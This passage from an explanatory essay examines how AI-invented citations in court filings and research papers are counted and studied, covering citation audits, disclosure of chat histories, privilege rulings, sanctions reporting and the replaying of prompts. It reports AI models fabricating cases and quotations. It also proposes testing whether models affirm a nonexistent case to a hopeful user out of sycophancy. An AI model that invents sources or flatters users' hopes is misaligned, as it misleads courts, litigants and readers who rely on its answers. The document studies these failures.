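Courts lack a random audit of filings, but researchers can do something close to one with scientific papers, because anyone can collect the papers in bulk and check their references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers on AI and computer security through an automatic checker. It flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 people checked by hand over about a month. They confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers. The share of affected papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

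Some of those papers predate ChatGPT, so people also produce invalid references without it. To account for this, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large collections of papers and counted only the increase over the earlier rate of titles that couldn't be found. It estimates that AI invented 146,932 references in 2025. The rate was highest, at 1.91% of references, on SSRN, a site for working papers in social science, law and the humanities.

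This audit also found that about 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to the preprint site arXiv passed its moderators. In a sample of biology preprints, 85% of such references remained in the versions journals published. Courts probably catch a larger share, because opposing lawyers have more reason to check than moderators and peer reviewers do, but nobody has measured this.

Most of the affected papers had only a few fabricated references among many real ones. If court briefs follow the same pattern, the best-known cases are unrepresentative, because a brief with 20 fabricated citations is much easier to catch than a brief with one.

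The audits don't agree well. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' figures imply at least one paper in 50 by 2025. The *Lancet* study verified only references with a permanent identifier, which an invented reference may well lack.

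Automatic checking can also greatly overcount fabricated citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined the reference lists of 50 survey papers on language models. Its first version reported that 17% of the references were fabricated. The corrected figure was about 0.14%, because most of the apparent fabrications came from errors in extracting and classifying the citations. In court, a lawyer wrongly accused of inventing a case can show the judge the case.

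| Source | Includes inventions nobody caught | Includes refusals | Shows the conversation | Who checks the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court records | No | No | Rarely | The judge, and usually an opponent |
| Incident databases | Rarely | No | Rarely | Mostly journalists and editors |
| Usage logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only to the developer | Usually another AI model |
| Reference audits | Yes | No | No | Software, sometimes people |

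### Asking for the chat history

Courts could fill some of these gaps by requiring filers to disclose the conversation behind a false citation, and a few have adopted narrower requirements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025) requires filers to name any AI tool they used, under penalty of perjury. This would supply most of the tool names missing from Pfefferkorn's sample, though filers could presumably write just "ChatGPT" without giving the version or prompt. According to EDRM's *Judicial Orders*, a California magistrate judge has told parties since 2023 to keep records such as prompts.

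Other courts ask about AI use only after something goes wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025) reports that the judge in *Lexos* ordered the lawyers to say which AI platform they had used. That order is probably why outsiders know that one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT to play a judge.

The main legal obstacle is confidentiality. American law protects private communications between lawyers and clients, and "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in February 2026, a woman suing her employer without a lawyer had used ChatGPT to prepare her filings. The National Law Review reports that the company asked for her prompts, the outputs and her activity logs, and that the judge refused because they were work product. If other courts agree, many such records could stay private, since people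 without lawyers account for about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database, according to UNC Law Library.

The same month, another federal judge reached the opposite result in *United States v. Heppner*, where a criminal defendant had used a public AI service to prepare documents about possible defences. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains that the judge found no lawyer–client privilege because the service was not a lawyer and its privacy policy allowed it to share what users typed. The judge also found that the documents weren't work product, because the defendant's lawyer hadn't told him to prepare them.

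A lawyer's own prompts are probably better protected. According to Dechert, the court in *Concord* accepted that prompts and AI settings can be work product. Commentators still disagree about *Heppner*. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision against an article arguing that the court got privilege wrong.

Expert witnesses may have the weakest claim to secrecy. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Connecticut case in which a magistrate judge ordered one side to produce its expert's prompts, treating them like any other part of the expert's method. In July 2026 the order was on hold while the court considered an objection. Under the same reasoning, the expert in *Kohls* would have had to produce the chat history that his opponents requested but never got.

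A judge can avoid some of these disputes by reading the conversation in private, as the judge in *Miller* planned to do. The judge could then publish only the request that led to the false citation, the model's reply, the date and the model version. That would provide useful evidence about the model while revealing little of the lawyer's strategy.

Disclosure also depends on people keeping their chat history. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026) reports that the lawyer, Harp, received a six-month suspension, a public reprimand and disqualification from the case. Two months earlier, the same judge had declined to fine, suspend or disqualify another lawyer, who had been open about using AI. The difference gives lawyers a strong reason to keep their chat history, at least if they learn of it before they delete anything.

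### Reporting every sanction

In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), the lawyer Oliver Roberts proposes that Congress require the federal courts' administrative office to publish figures on AI-related sanctions. The office already has to publish similar yearly figures on sanctions against debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases. Nothing suggests that Congress has acted on the proposal.

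An official count would be more reliable than lists that depend on volunteers and search terms, but it would add most where the existing lists are already strongest. In June 2026, UNC Law Library compared Charlotin's US cases with the decisions that Lexis and Westlaw had marked as discussing suspect citations:

| List | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 |
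| Lexis | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 |

The federal counts are within about 10% of one another, but Westlaw has fewer than half as many state cases as Charlotin, a gap that a federal requirement would not narrow.

Counting only sanctions would also leave out warnings. In a Michigan immigration case from July 2026, a government lawyer cited *Taylor v. Hott*, which does not exist. The judge concluded that AI had probably produced the citation but imposed no sanction, according to UIC Law Library. A better rule would cover every finding of a false citation and require disclosure of the tool, version and type of error.

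Another proposal would help courts find more false citations. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports that Shay Elbaum wants filers to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. Free databases often can't confirm those cases.

### Replaying the prompts

If a prompt is recorded, researchers can rerun it on newer models and on the original, if that is still available. SCOTUSblog did something similar with 50 questions about the Supreme Court. In 2023, ChatGPT got 21 right. *We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases* repeated the questions in 2025, and GPT-4o got 29 right, o3-mini 36 and o1 45. GPT-4o invented the quotation in the title, without being asked for one, and attributed it to Chief Justice Roberts while explaining why the Court bans cameras.

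The test was small, and SCOTUSblog had published its original questions and corrections, so later models may have been trained on them. The prompts in *Mata* have the same problem on a larger scale. Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his decision, and according to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both briefly included its full text, with working links. A current model that refuses to summarise *Varghese* may do so only because its training data covered the scandal.

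Prompts from court cases are also a biased sample, because each one comes from a failure. A new model will probably do better on them than the old one did, even if it is no better in general. Williams and colleagues report results for a set of real prompts that OpenAI keeps because they made earlier models misbehave. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common in real use, tests on these prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time for the same types. Researchers should therefore mix prompts from court cases with ordinary legal requests, and run each prompt many times on both the old and new models.

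Legal research tools are harder to replay because their answers depend on what a search returned that day. OpenAI's researchers faced a similar problem with coding agents and had another model imitate the missing tools. When that model had only limited information, a judge model mistook its version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With the original conversation, the right files, past tool results and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. If a legal tool saved its search results with each answer, researchers could use the same approach to replay an answer that cited an invented case.

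The best use of replays would be to ask a model twice about an invented case from a court record, once as a user who hopes the case is real and once as a user who doubts it. Under the illustrative numbers above, a yes to the hopeful user and a no to the doubtful one would favour sycophancy over a capability limit by three to one (0.9 × 0.7 against 0.7 × 0.3). The same result with three different invented cases would raise the odds to 27 to one. Reaching those odds from recorded assurances to hopeful users alone would take about 13 of them, and *Mata* contains at most a few.
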